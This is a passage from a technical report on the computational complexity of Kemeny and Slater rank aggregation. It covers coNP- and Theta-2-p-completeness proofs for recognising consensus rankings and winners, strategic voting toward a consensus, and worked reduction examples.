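Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978), in *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, constructed examples in which local search can get stuck at a bad tour, without assuming that P and NP differ. For every *k* at least 2, they describe 8*k* cities with a single optimal tour and 2^(*k*−1)(*k* − 1)! second-best tours. The second-best tours can be arbitrarily long, and changing fewer than 3*k* of their links never improves them. They ran a version of the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, a leading local search method at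 the time, 99 times on examples with 24 and 40 cities. It never found the optimal tour and stopped at a second-best one 89 times. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra cite the 1978 paper for the theorem on recognising optimal tours, but the theorem is in the 1977 paper.

### Voting for the consensus one wants

Suppose a group of voters wants a particular ranking *X* to be a consensus and knows how everyone else will vote. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that if any combination of the group's votes makes *X* a consensus, then *X* is also a consensus when every member of the group votes *X*.

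To see why, start with votes that make *X* a consensus and let one member of the group switch from a vote μ to *X*. Write *d* for the Kendall tau distance. The cost of *X* falls by *d*(μ, *X*), and the cost of any other ranking *Y* falls by *d*(μ, *Y*) − *d*(*X*, *Y*). The triangle inequality states that going from μ to *Y* by way of *X* is never shorter than going directly, so

$$d(\mu,Y)-d(X,Y)\;\le\; d(\mu,X).$$

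No other ranking gains more from the switch than *X* does, so *X* is still a consensus. The other members can then switch one at a time.

Under some voting rules, a voter who wants a particular ranking may have to vote for a different one. With four candidates, the Borda rule gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from the top to the bottom of each vote and ranks the candidates by their totals. In an example by Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, two voters cast *abcd*, two cast *bacd* and one casts *bcad*. A sixth voter wants the outcome *abcd*. Voting *abcd* leaves *b* ahead of *a* by 15 points to 14. Voting *acdb* produces the desired order, with 14 points for *a*, 13 for *b*, 8 for *c* and 1 for *d*. Under the Kemeny rule, voting *abcd* is enough in this election, because it ties *a* with *b* and makes *abcd* one of two consensuses. For Borda, deciding whether a group of voters can bring about a given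 ranking is NP-complete.

Under the Kemeny rule, removing voters is less straightforward than adding votes, because the best voter to remove is not always the one whose vote is furthest from the desired ranking. Suppose three voters cast *abc*, one casts *acb* and one casts *cba*, and someone who wants *acb* to be a consensus may remove one of them. Removing an *abc* voter ties *b* with *c* and makes *acb* a consensus. If the *cba* voter is removed, whose vote is furthest from *acb*, *b* still beats *c* by 3 to 1 and *abc* is the only consensus. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that choosing which voters to remove is harder than any problem in NP or coNP, under the usual assumptions.

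These questions become much easier if the aim is only to bring *X* within a given total distance of the votes. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, give polynomial algorithms for doing this by paying voters to change their votes, paying for swaps of neighbouring candidates, or removing votes at a cost. This is easier because the distance of *X* depends only on *X* and the votes, whereas making *X* a consensus also requires that no other ranking has a smaller total distance. Jain and Thakur list bribery towards a consensus as coNP-complete, citing the result on manipulation. That result shows coNP-hardness, because with no money to spend the question is ordinary recognition. But it does not show that the bribery problem is in coNP, because it applies to a fixed group of voters, while a briber also has to choose whom to pay.

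For a fixed group, we need only decide whether voting *X* succeeds. We can add the group's votes to the profile and check whether *X* is a consensus, so the problem is in coNP. It is coNP-complete because the recognition problem is the special case where the group is empty. The members always know to vote *X*, but they may have no practical way to find out whether that will be enough.

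## Recognising a claimed consensus in a tournament

The elections in the previous section have an even number of voters and many majority ties, because Karp's graphs leave many pairs of vertices without an arc. Without ties, every missing arc must be given a direction, and this adds more backward arcs. The score reductions still work, since they need the optimum only up to a small error, but recognition must be exact because a ranking with even one backward arc too many is not a consensus.

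For the Kemeny rule, the earlier method of copying the profile and adding one vote also works here if the extra vote is the claimed consensus *X*. This vote adds nothing to the Kemeny score of *X* and at least 1 to the score of every other ranking. If *X* was a consensus before, it is now the only one. If some ranking had a lower score than *X*, copying the profile enough times keeps its score lower despite the extra vote.

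In the example of the path with edges *ab* and *bc*, the ranking falsely claimed to be a consensus had a Kemeny score of 102 in an election with 14 voters, and a better ranking had a score of 100. Eight copies of that election plus one extra vote give 113 voters. The claimed ranking then has a score of 816 and the better one 808.

As with the score problem, this method fails for the Slater rule. It also does not cover Kemeny elections in which all margins are equal. Hudry's *On the complexity of Slater's problems* (2010) left open how hard it is to recognise a Slater consensus in a tournament. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra later proved that the problem is coNP-complete.

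### An optimum known only within a range

Their proof starts from Conitzer's reduction from MAX-SAT, which produces a tournament directly. For a formula with *p* variables and *q* clauses, of which at most *s* can be true together, the smallest number of backward arcs is

$$pM^2 + (3pq-s)M + r, \qquad 0 \le r \le \frac{q(q-1)}{2}.$$

The remainder *r* comes from the arcs among the *q* clause candidates, whose directions Conitzer leaves open.

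A reduction to recognition must output a ranking that attains the minimum if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Constructing this ranking requires an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, which is NP-hard to find in general. It also requires the right value of *r*. The candidate of a satisfied clause must be placed inside the gadget of a variable that makes the clause true, so the assignment partly determines the order of the clause candidates, and this order may disagree with some of their arcs. The number of such arcs can differ between optimal assignments, and choosing between these assignments is a further optimisation problem.

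Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra avoid both difficulties. They change the formula so that an optimal assignment is obvious if the formula is unsatisfiable, and they direct the free arcs to suit that assignment.

### A formula with a built-in assignment

Let φ be a formula with the clauses *D*₁, …, *D*₍*q*−1₎ over the variables *x*₂, …, *x*ₚ. Deciding whether φ is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete. The reduction adds a new variable *x*₁ to every clause, and one new clause at the end:

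$$(x_1 \lor D_1),\; \ldots,\; (x_1 \lor D_{q-1}),\; (\lnot x_1).$$

Making *x*₁ true satisfies every clause except the last, whatever the values of the other variables. Making it false satisfies the last clause and leaves the original clauses of φ to be satisfied. The maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied is therefore *q* if φ is satisfiable and *q* − 1 if it is not. The assignment that makes every variable true always satisfies *q* − 1 clauses, so it misses the target of *q* by one, as the travelling salesman tour of length *n* + 1 missed its target in the previous section.

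Now apply Conitzer's reduction to the extended formula. Let *c*₁, …, *c*_*q* be the clause candidates, and let each of them beat all those with a higher index. The claimed consensus *X* starts with

+*x*₁, *c*₁, …, *c*₍*q*−1₎, −*x*₁, *c*_*q*, *a*₁, *b*₁, *d*₁, *e*₁,

followed by the gadgets of *x*₂, …, *x*ₚ, each in the order +*x*, −*x*, *a*, *b*, *d*, *e* that stands for "true". We can count its backward arcs exactly.

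| Arcs | Backward arcs in *X* |
|---|---|
| between blocks | *pM*² |
| between the blocks and each of *c*₁, …, *c*₍*q*−1₎ | (3*p* − 1)*M* |
| between the blocks and *c*_*q* | 3*pM* |
| among the clause candidates | 0 |

Each of the first *q* − 1 clause candidates comes after the block +*x*₁ and before the other blocks of that gadget. It therefore agrees with four of the six blocks there and with three of the six in every other gadget. The last clause candidate agrees with three blocks in every gadget. The clause candidates appear in index order, so all the arcs among them are forward. The total is

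$$pM^2 + (3pq-q+1)M.$$

If φ is unsatisfiable, then *s* = *q* − 1, and no ranking can have fewer backward arcs than this, because *r* is never negative. So *X* is a consensus. If φ is satisfiable, then *s* = *q*, and some ranking has at most

$$pM^2 + (3pq-q)M + \frac{q(q-1)}{2}$$

backward arcs. Since *M* is larger than *q*(*q* − 1)/2, *X* has more and is not a consensus. Recognising a Slater consensus in a tournament is therefore coNP-complete.

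The result carries over to the Kemeny rule if we choose votes that give every pair of candidates a margin of 1. If we start with *X* as the first vote, we need 2*b* + 1 voters, where *b* is the number of backward arcs in *X*.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra also build a solution into a problem that is probably harder than any in coNP. The problem is to decide whether a given set of vertices is a smallest set whose removal destroys all cliques of a certain size, where a clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Their graph encodes a formula with two groups of *n* variables. Removing some *n* vertices is enough exactly when some assignment to the first group makes the formula false for every assignment to the second. A certain set of *n* + 1 vertices always works, so this set is minimum exactly when no such assignment to the first group exists. The problem is complete for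 $\Pi_2^p$, the class whose typical problem is to decide whether *every* choice for one group of variables leaves *some* good choice for another.

### Where the last clause candidate goes

A footnote in Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra's proof gives a slightly different ranking, which starts with +*x*₁, followed by all the clause candidates, including *c*_*q*. With the gadget in Conitzer's 2005 report, this puts *c*_*q* one block too high. Its clause is "not *x*₁", so *c*_*q* loses to −*x*₁, *d*₁ and *e*₁ but beats +*x*₁, *a*₁ and *b*₁. Four of its possible positions in the first gadget compare as follows.

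| Position of *c*_*q* | Blocks it agrees with | Agreements | Clause candidates in index order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| above +*x*₁ | +*x*₁, *a*₁, *b*₁ | 3*M* | no |
| between +*x*₁ and −*x*₁ | *a*₁, *b*₁ | 2*M* | yes |
| between −*x*₁ and *a*₁ | −*x*₁, *a*₁, *b*₁ | 3*M* | yes |
| below *e*₁ | −*x*₁, *d*₁, *e*₁ | 3*M* | yes |

Taken literally, the footnote gives a ranking with *M* more backward arcs than *X*. This ranking would never be a consensus, so the reduction would map every formula to a "no" instance. Moving *c*_*q* down past the block −*x*₁ fixes this and preserves the index order. The main text of the proof only places the clause candidates with the part of the ranking that belongs to *x*₁, which is also true of the corrected ranking, so the theorem still holds.

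### One true claim and one false claim

The formula with clauses (*x*₂) and (not *x*₂) is unsatisfiable, while the formula with the single clause (*x*₂) is satisfiable. The reduction turns these formulas into the following tournaments, with *M* as small as Conitzer's bound allows.

| | (*x*₂) and (not *x*₂) | (*x*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Extended formula | (*x*₁ or *x*₂), (*x*₁ or not *x*₂), (not *x*₁) | (*x*₁ or *x*₂), (not *x*₁) |
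| Block size *M* | 46 | 29 |
| Candidates | 555 | 350 |
| Backward arcs in the claimed ranking | 4,968 | 2,001 |
| Smallest possible number | 4,968 | 1,973 |
| Is the claimed ranking a consensus? | yes | no |

For the unsatisfiable formula, the claimed ranking is

+*x*₁, *c*₁, *c*₂, −*x*₁, *c*₃, *a*₁, *b*₁, *d*₁, *e*₁, +*x*₂, −*x*₂, *a*₂, *b*₂, *d*₂, *e*₂.

Each gadget contributes 46² = 2,116 backward arcs. The candidates *c*₁ and *c*₂ each disagree with five blocks and *c*₃ with six, which adds 16 × 46 = 736. At most two of the three clauses can be true together, so no ranking has fewer backward arcs. With *c*₃ directly after *c*₂, as in the footnote, the total would be 5,014.

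For the satisfiable formula, the claimed ranking is

+*x*₁, *c*₁, −*x*₁, *c*₂, *a*₁, *b*₁, *d*₁, *e*₁, +*x*₂, −*x*₂, *a*₂, *b*₂, *d*₂, *e*₂,

with 2 × 29² + 11 × 29 = 2,001 backward arcs. Making *x*₁ false and *x*₂ true satisfies both clauses and gives the better ranking

−*x*₁, *c*₂, *a*₁, +*x*₁, *b*₁, *d*₁, *e*₁, +*x*₂, *c*₁, −*x*₂, *a*₂, *b*₂, *d*₂, *e*₂.

Here each clause candidate disagrees with only five blocks, which saves 29 backward arcs. One backward arc is added back because *c*₂ has to go into the first gadget and *c*₁ into the second, although *c*₁ beats *c*₂. The minimum is therefore 1,973. The remainder *r* is not zero here, but the reduction still works because it requires the exact optimum only when the formula is unsatisfiable.

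With all margins equal to 1, the two elections need 9,937 and 4,003 voters. In the second election, the ranking falsely claimed to be a consensus has a Kemeny score of 122,213,076, and the optimum is 122,213,048.

### Three voters and a claimed independent set

The seven votes that Bachmeier and colleagues constructed for MAX-SAT tournaments do not help reduce these numbers, because the construction requires every variable to occur exactly three times, while *x*₁ occurs in every clause of the extended formula. Madarasi proved that recognition is coNP-complete for three voters by adapting the three-voter reduction for the score. The voters again split 2 to 1 on every pair of candidates, so the result holds for both the Kemeny and Slater rules.

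The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a given set *S* of vertices is a maximum independent set of a graph *H*. This problem is coNP-complete because recognising a minimum vertex cover is coNP-complete, and a vertex cover is minimum exactly when the remaining vertices form a maximum independent set. If *S* is not independent, the reduction outputs a fixed false claim that *acb* is a consensus ranking for the votes *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. The claim is false because *acb* has two backward arcs and another ranking has only one.

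Otherwise, let *H* have *p* vertices and *q* edges. Each vertex again gets six blocks with exactly two best orders, 234516 and 245163, so every ranking in the standard form describes the set *Y* of vertices whose blocks have the second order. Extra candidates in block 1 again act as a reward for putting the vertex into *Y*, but the reward now depends on whether the vertex belongs to *S*. Block 1 has *M* + *p* + 2 candidates if it does and *M* + *p* + 1 if it does not. All the other blocks have *M*.

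Each edge gets a block of *p* + 3 candidates instead of a single one, and each of them costs *M* more if both ends of the edge are in *Y*. Write *e*(*Y*) for the number of edges inside *Y*. Apart from a constant and a small error, the set *Y* then reduces the number of backward arcs by

$$M\bigl((p+1)\,|Y| + |Y \cap S| - (p+3)\,e(Y)\bigr).$$

If *Y* contains both ends of an edge, removing one of them loses a reward of at most (*p* + 2)*M* and avoids a penalty of at least (*p* + 3)*M*, so the best sets are independent. Among independent sets, each additional vertex adds (*p* + 1)*M*, which is more than any possible difference in the overlap with *S*. A larger independent set is therefore always better, and the overlap matters only between sets of equal size, where it favours *S*.

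The four-cycle *a*–*b*–*c*–*d*–*a* has two maximum independent sets, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}. The next table gives the saving, in units of *M*, for a true claim and a false one.

| Set *Y* | Edges inside *Y* | Saving if the claim is {*a*, *c*} | Saving if the claim is {*a*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *c*} | 0 | **12** | **11** |
| {*b*, *d*} | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| {*a*} | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 1 | 4 | 4 |
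| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| all four vertices | 4 | −6 | −7 |

If *S* is a maximum independent set, every other set saves at least *M* less; otherwise, some larger independent set saves at least *M* more. Madarasi sets *M* to 20(*p* + *q* + 1)⁵, more than four times the largest possible error, so the error cannot reverse either comparison. For the four-cycle, *M* is 1,180,980, and the claimed set {*a*, *c*} gives an election with 56,687,090 candidates and three voters.

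### Completing the ranking with a minimum cut

The set *S* determines the order of all the vertex blocks in the claimed ranking, but not the positions of the edge blocks. Those positions must also be exactly right, or a true claim about *S* could become a false claim about the ranking.

Madarasi numbers the vertices so that those in *S* come first. If an edge has one end in *S*, its block has only one good position, directly after blocks 2 and 3 of the other end. Any other position adds almost *M* disagreements with the tournament for each candidate in the block. If neither end is in *S*, there is a good position at each end, and the number of disagreements differs only slightly between the two. The best choice for one edge can then depend on the choices for other edges, because the order of their blocks determines which arcs between them disagree with the ranking.

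With many edges, there are too many combinations to try. But the costs have a special form that makes the best combination easy to find. For two undecided edges, let *C*(*y*, *z*) be the number of backward arcs between their blocks, where *y* and *z* are 0 for an edge block at its lower-numbered end and 1 for one at its higher-numbered end. Madarasi checks all the ways in which the four ends can be arranged and finds that always

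$$C(0,0)+C(1,1) \;\le\; C(0,1)+C(1,0).$$

For example, suppose the first edge runs from vertex 1 to vertex 3 and the second from vertex 2 to vertex 4. Two of the three voters rank the first edge's block above the second's. The blocks end up in the wrong order only if the first edge uses vertex 3 and the second uses vertex 2. If one edge lies inside the other, as with 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, the order depends only on which vertex the outer edge uses, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

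We can minimise costs of this form by finding a minimum cut in a network with a source, a sink and one vertex for each undecided edge. A cut divides the network into a source side and a sink side. An edge block goes to its lower end if its vertex is on the source side and to its higher end if its vertex is on the sink side. The capacities of the links from the source side to the sink side add up to the cost of these choices, apart from a constant. The inequality is necessary because a link can add to the cost when its two vertices are on different sides, but not when they are on the same side. A minimum cut gives the best positions, and polynomial algorithms can find one. If opposite choices had given lower costs instead, the same step could have involved a maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

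The completed ranking has as few backward arcs as any ranking that describes *S*, so it is a consensus exactly when *S* is a maximum independent set. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra had to build a solution into their formula, because an ordinary formula comes without one. This reduction doesn't need that step, because *S* is part of the source problem's input and a minimum cut extends it to a full ranking.

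### Recognising the only consensus

A claim that a ranking is the *only* consensus is stronger, and the formula reduction does not show how hard it is to check, because even when *X* is a consensus, moving *c*_*q* to the bottom gives another. Madarasi's first construction may likewise allow several equally good placements of the edge blocks.

To remove these alternatives, Madarasi adds (*p* + *q* + 1)² candidates to block 2 of every vertex. Neither of the two best orders has a backward arc at block 2, so the rewards for the vertices stay the same, and the extra candidates affect only where the edge blocks should go. An edge candidate moving from the lower-numbered end of its edge to the higher-numbered end passes block 2 of every vertex after the first end, up to and including the second. Each pass raises the cost before the midpoint of the edge and lowers it afterwards. One or two more of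 these blocks lie after the midpoint than before it, so the extra candidates give the higher-numbered end a lower cost. The difference is large enough to outweigh the additional candidates in the first blocks and any arcs between edge blocks.

Every edge block now has one best position, at the edge's higher-numbered end. This also holds for edges with an end in *S*, because the vertices in *S* have the lowest numbers. Edge blocks in the same position also have a unique best order, by their lower-numbered ends. So if *S* is a maximum independent set, only one ranking with unbroken blocks is optimal.

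The remaining step is to rule out consensuses that split a block. Such a consensus existed in the earlier example with three blocks of two candidates in a cycle, but there three rankings with unbroken blocks tied for the best score. Madarasi proves that no consensus splits a block when the best ranking with unbroken blocks is unique and the majorities inside each block form an order.

Suppose some other ranking were also a consensus. We can gather its blocks one at a time without increasing the number of backward arcs, and the result must be the unique best ranking with unbroken blocks. Let *Q* be the block moved in the last step that changes the ranking. All the other candidates are already in their final order. The final position of *Q* is strictly better than any other position between blocks, since otherwise the best ranking would not be unique. It is also better than any position inside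 another block, because passing each member of that block changes the number of backward arcs by the same amount, so one end of the block is better than any point inside it. Gathering *Q* in its final position and order would therefore reduce the number of backward arcs, which is impossible because the ranking was already a consensus.

So the claimed ranking is the only consensus if *S* is a maximum independent set, and is not a consensus otherwise. Recognising a unique consensus is therefore coNP-complete for three voters. The enlarged blocks also give a second proof for ordinary recognition, one that does not need a minimum cut. For the four-cycle with the claim {*a*, *c*}, they add only 324 candidates.

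Adding pairs of opposite votes extends both results to every larger odd number of voters. For four voters, where hard cases require ties, Madarasi uses an idea similar to the extra vote for *X* at the start of this section. The construction repeats every arc of a hard tournament and adds one arc from each candidate in the claimed ranking to the next. None of the added arcs is backward in the claimed ranking, but at least one is backward in any other, so if the claimed ranking was one of several consensuses, it becomes the only one.

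## Deciding which candidate can come first

A candidate wins under the Kemeny or Slater rule if it comes first in at least one consensus ranking. There is no obvious short proof that a candidate wins or that it doesn't, because both answers depend on exact minimum levels of disagreement, and a ranking gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

Spakowski (2005), in *Completeness for Parallel Access to NP and Counting Class Separations*, illustrates the difficulty with the simpler question of whether a graph's smallest vertex cover has an odd number of vertices. A cover with three vertices proves that the smallest has at most three, but it doesn't show whether the smallest cover's size is odd or even.

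For both problems, we can find the exact optimum by asking an NP oracle about every possible value in one batch, so both are in $\Theta_2^p$. This is only an upper bound on the difficulty of the winner problem, and for some voting rules, finding the winner is much easier than computing the scores. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2019) gives an example with voters who only approve or disapprove of each candidate. Under Young's rule, a candidate's score is the size of the largest group of voters among whom it loses no pairwise comparison. This score is NP-hard to compute, even with such votes. But with these votes, some candidate always loses no comparison among all the voters, and the candidates with this property are the winners, so we can find them without computing the other scores.

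The Kemeny rule has no such shortcut, because its winner problem is $\Theta_2^p$-complete. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, had already proved the same for a voting system that Lewis Carroll proposed in 1876. They point out that such a problem cannot be NP-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, and each new level has an oracle for the level below. If a $\Theta_2^p$-complete problem were in NP, every higher level would equal NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

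### Comparing two vertex covers

The 2005 proof by Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel is a chain of three reductions. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2016) restates the chain for weighted graphs. The chain starts from the problem of deciding, given two graphs *G* and *H* with equally many vertices, whether the smallest vertex cover of *G* is no larger than that of *H*. Wagner proved in 1987 that this problem is $\Theta_2^p$-complete.

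The first reduction turns the comparison into a question about one vertex. It adds an isolated vertex *v* to *G* and an isolated vertex *w* to *H*, then joins every vertex on the first side to every vertex on the second. A vertex cover of the new graph must contain one side completely, since otherwise it would miss an edge between the sides. If it contains all of *H* and *w*, it also needs only a cover of *G*. If it contains all of *G* and *v*, it also needs only a cover of *H*, which doesn't require *w*. The two sides have the same size, so some smallest cover contains *w* exactly when the smallest cover of *G* is at most as large as that of *H*.

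Karp's construction then replaces each vertex *u* with an arc from *u* to *u′*. Some smallest cover contains *w* exactly when some smallest feedback arc set contains the arc from *w* to *w′*, which is the only arc that enters *w′*.

The last reduction uses McGarvey's construction to turn the graph into votes. If *w′* comes first in a consensus, every arc into *w′* is backward, so the backward arcs form a smallest feedback arc set that contains every arc into *w′*. Conversely, if we remove such a set, no remaining arc enters *w′*, so we can rank it first. Candidate *w′* is therefore a Kemeny winner exactly when the original comparison holds. Each reduction keeps track of one element of the solution as well as the solution's size, whereas a reduction for the score only has to keep track of the size.

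For example, let *G* have two vertices and no edge, and let *H* have two vertices joined by an edge. The combined graph has six vertices and ten edges, which gives 12 candidates and 52 voters. The smallest cover consists of *w* and the two vertices of *H*. The lowest total distance is 1,696, and *w′* comes first in a ranking that attains it. Every ranking with *v′* first has a total distance of at least 1,698, though *v′* would win if the comparison were reversed.

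Placing a midpoint on every arc, as in the four-voter proof for the score, preserves the answer, so the winner problem is $\Theta_2^p$-complete for four voters. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra also consider profiles that list each distinct vote once, with the number of voters who cast it. A count of a billion then takes only ten digits, so there can be exponentially many possible scores. That is too many for one batch of questions, but a binary search still works. They prove that the winner problem for such profiles is complete for $\Delta_2^p$, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle when its questions may depend on earlier answers. If there are only four distinct votes, the problem is again in $\Theta_2^p$, however large the counts are. With four candidates, for example, a ranking has one of seven distances to each vote, so at most 7⁴ = 2,401 total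 distances are possible.

### Optimal rankings of an unintended form

The chain uses majority ties, so it does not establish the complexity of the Slater winner problem for tournaments. Conitzer's reduction from MAX-SAT produces tournaments, but it was designed for the Slater score, and optimal rankings that don't affect the proof about the score can put the wrong candidate first.

In the tournament for the two clauses (*x*) and (not *x*), the smallest number of backward arcs is 374, and both truth values of *x* attain it. However, the top candidates of the blocks +*x* and −*x* are not both Slater winners. Which one wins depends on the arc between the clause candidates *c*₁ and *c*₂, whose direction made no difference in the score problem. Suppose that *c*₁ beats *c*₂. When *x* is false, *c*₂ goes directly below the block −*x*, while *c*₁ does equally well above or below the entire gadget.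 The arc from *c*₁ to *c*₂ breaks this tie and puts *c*₁ at the very top. The Slater winners are then *c*₁ and the top candidate of +*x*. If *c*₂ beats *c*₁ instead, they are *c*₂ and the top candidate of −*x*.

Rankings that split a block are another possible source of unintended winners. The proof that some consensus keeps every block together moves pieces of a block up or down, and moving the top piece down could replace the first candidate. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, by Michael Lampis, shows that the lower piece can always be moved up instead. Suppose a consensus places a group of outsiders between two pieces of a block. Exactly half of these outsiders must beat the block, because otherwise moving one of the pieces past them would improve the ranking. Moving either piece therefore leaves the ranking equally good. Moving the lower piece up keeps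 the first candidate in place, so every Slater winner comes first in some consensus with unbroken blocks.

### Rewarding true variables

Lampis starts from a formula that is true when all its variables are false, with one variable singled out. The question is whether that variable is true in at least one of the satisfying assignments with the most true variables.

To show that this is $\Theta_2^p$-complete, Lampis reduces from the problem of deciding whether the largest independent set of a graph has an odd number of vertices. For a graph with *n* vertices, the formula has *n* + 1 variables for each vertex, all forced to be equal, and clauses that forbid choosing both ends of an edge. Another *n* variables record whether the number of vertices chosen so far is odd, and the last of them is the special variable. Each chosen vertex makes *n* + 1 variables true, more than all the recording variables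 can contribute, so a larger independent set always makes more variables true. On a path with three vertices, choosing the two ends makes 8 + 2 = 10 variables true, and choosing only the middle makes 4 + 2 = 6 true. The best assignment therefore chooses the two ends and leaves the special variable false, because two is even.

The tournament again has six blocks for each variable. Lampis draws arcs from the loser to the winner and puts the winner last. This report reverses both conventions and uses the block names from Conitzer's gadget. The 3-cycle at the top of the gadget runs in the opposite direction to Conitzer's, so +*x* beats *a*, *a* beats −*x*, and −*x* beats +*x*. The clause arcs are the same as in the seven-voter version, but each clause now has a block of candidates instead of a single candidate.

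Let *L* be the size of a large block, used for the variables, and *S* the size of a small block, used for the clauses. Block *a* of each variable gets 2 extra candidates, and block *a* of the special variable gets 3. The extra candidates matter only when the backward arc of the 3-cycle involves *a*.

| Order of the first three blocks | Value of *x* | Backward arc between blocks | Cost for an ordinary variable | Cost for the special variable |
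|---|---|---|---|---|
| +*x*, *a*, −*x* | true | −*x* → +*x* | *L*² | *L*² |
| −*x*, +*x*, *a* | false | *a* → −*x* | *L*² + 2*L* | *L*² + 3*L* |
| *a*, −*x*, +*x* | none | +*x* → *a* | *L*² + 2*L* | *L*² + 3*L* |

Let the formula have *p* variables and *q* clauses. For a satisfying assignment with *k* true variables, the best ranking has

$$pL^2 + (3p-1)q\,LS + \bigl(2(p-k)+\delta\bigr)L + r$$

backward arcs, where δ is 0 if the special variable is true and 1 if it is false. The remainder *r* comes from the arcs among the clause blocks and from the few extra candidates. Lampis chooses the sizes so that *r* is always less than *L*. Leaving a clause unsatisfied would add at least *LS* backward arcs, more than any rewards for true variables could recover, so every consensus with unbroken blocks describes a satisfying assignment.

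With three variables, the factor in front of *L* takes these values:

| Number of true variables | Special variable true | Special variable false |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 7 |

One more true variable always outweighs the special variable, but the special variable decides between assignments with equally many true variables. Without its third extra candidate, such assignments would differ only in the remainder, and arbitrary arcs among the clause blocks would determine the winner, as in the two-clause example. Giving the special variable two extra candidates and every other variable one would not be enough either, because two other true variables would then tie with the special variable alone.

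The gadget of the special variable beats all the others, so it is ranked first. No clause block can be ranked above it, because every clause is satisfied and its block must go inside the gadget of a variable that makes it true. The top candidate of the special variable's block +*x* is therefore a Slater winner exactly when the special variable is true in some best assignment. In that case it is also the only winner, so the same reduction also covers deciding whether a candidate is the *only* possible winner.

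Lampis sets *S* to (*p* + *q*)⁵ and *L* to (*p* + *q*)²⁵, so a formula with five variables and five clauses gives blocks of 10²⁵ candidates. The argument requires far fewer, because its inequalities already hold for a formula of this size with *S* = 16 and *L* = 9,281. The tournament then has 278,521 candidates.

Seven voters can produce these tournaments if the formula has a suitable form. Lampis replaces each variable with *q* copies, adds a ring of clauses that forces the copies to be equal, and then applies the technique of correcting pairs. Every satisfying assignment now has *q* times as many true variables as before, so the same assignments are still the best.

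### Two independent sets and three voters

Madarasi reduces the number of voters to three and treats four questions together: whether a candidate comes first in some consensus, whether it comes first in every consensus, whether one candidate is above another in some consensus, and whether it is above the other in every consensus. In the four-candidate profile, *a* is above *b* in *abcd* and *cabd* but not in *bcad*, while *a* is above *d* in all three. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* credits Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe with an earlier proof that the unique-winner problem for the Kemeny rule is $\Theta_2^p$-complete, without a limit on the number of voters.

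Asking the oracle about every score at once shows that all four questions are in $\Theta_2^p$. For the questions about every consensus, the oracle checks for low-scoring rankings that lack the property, and the answer is "yes" if every ranking that lacks it has a score above the optimum.

To prove hardness, Madarasi starts from the problem of deciding, for two graphs *G* and *H*, whether α(*G*) is larger than α(*H*), where α is the size of a largest independent set. The reduction builds one side from two copies of *G* and one isolated vertex, and the other from two copies of *H* and two isolated vertices, one of them called *v*. It then joins every vertex on the first side to every vertex on the second, so an independent set must lie on one side. The largest on the first side has 2α(*G*) + 1 vertices, and the largest on the second has 2α(*H*) + 2. These sizes are never equal, because the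 first is odd and the second is even. If α(*G*) is larger than α(*H*), no largest independent set of the combined graph contains *v*. Otherwise all of them do. Asking whether *v* is in some largest independent set therefore gives the same answer as asking whether it is in every one, and the election has to preserve this.

The votes come from the three-voter reduction for the score. In that reduction, the six blocks of each vertex have two best orders, 234516 if the vertex is outside the described set and 245163 if it is inside. The gadget of *v* is at the top, and two new candidates, *c* and *d*, beat everything below it. Candidate *d* also beats all six blocks of the gadget, while *c* beats *d* and blocks 1, 2, 3 and 6 but loses to blocks 4 and 5.

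| | *v* outside the set | *v* in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Best order at the top | *c*, *d*, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6 | *d*, 2, 4, 5, *c*, 1, 6, 3 |
| Backward arcs at *c* and *d* | 2*M* | *M* + 1 |
| The same with *c* first | 2*M* | 2*M* |

In the first order, *c* has to pass blocks 2 and 3 to get below blocks 4 and 5, and passing them cancels the gain. In the second order, it has to pass only block 2, so moving down is worthwhile.

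Including *v* in the set thus saves almost *M* backward arcs at *c*. To compensate, Madarasi gives block 1 of *v* one extra candidate instead of the usual two. Including *v* then saves 2*M* − 1 backward arcs in total, and including any other vertex saves 2*M*. Each edge has a block of three candidates, which together produce 3*M* more backward arcs if both its ends are in the set. Removing one end of such an edge always reduces the number of backward arcs, so the best sets are the largest independent sets.

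When *v* is outside every largest independent set, the construction so far guarantees only that *some* consensus has *c* first. Consensuses of an unintended form could still put another candidate first. Madarasi rules them out by adding a candidate *z*, which loses to *c* and beats everyone else. If *c* is first, *z* can go directly below it without adding a backward arc. If some candidate *x* is above *c*, no position for *z* is both below *c* and above *x*, so *z* adds at least one backward arc. Every ranking without *c* on top is therefore worse than the optimum.

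When *v* belongs to every largest independent set, adding *z* must not reverse the result. In that case, every ranking with *c* above *d*, including those with *c* first, had at least two more backward arcs than the optimum before *z* was added. Adding *z* gives the best rankings only one more backward arc, which is too few to close this gap. So either every consensus has *c* first, and therefore above *d*, or no consensus has *c* first or above *d*. The four questions therefore have the same answer, and each is $\Theta_2^p$-complete for three voters. This also holds for the Slater rule, because the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair of candidates.

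In the earlier example, *G* is two separate vertices and *H* is two joined vertices. The largest independent sets on the two sides have 5 and 4 vertices, so *c* comes first in every consensus. Every block except the small ones for the edges has at least 19,360 candidates. The election has 2,555,640 candidates and three voters, whereas the 2005 chain turned the same comparison into an election with 12 candidates and 52 voters.

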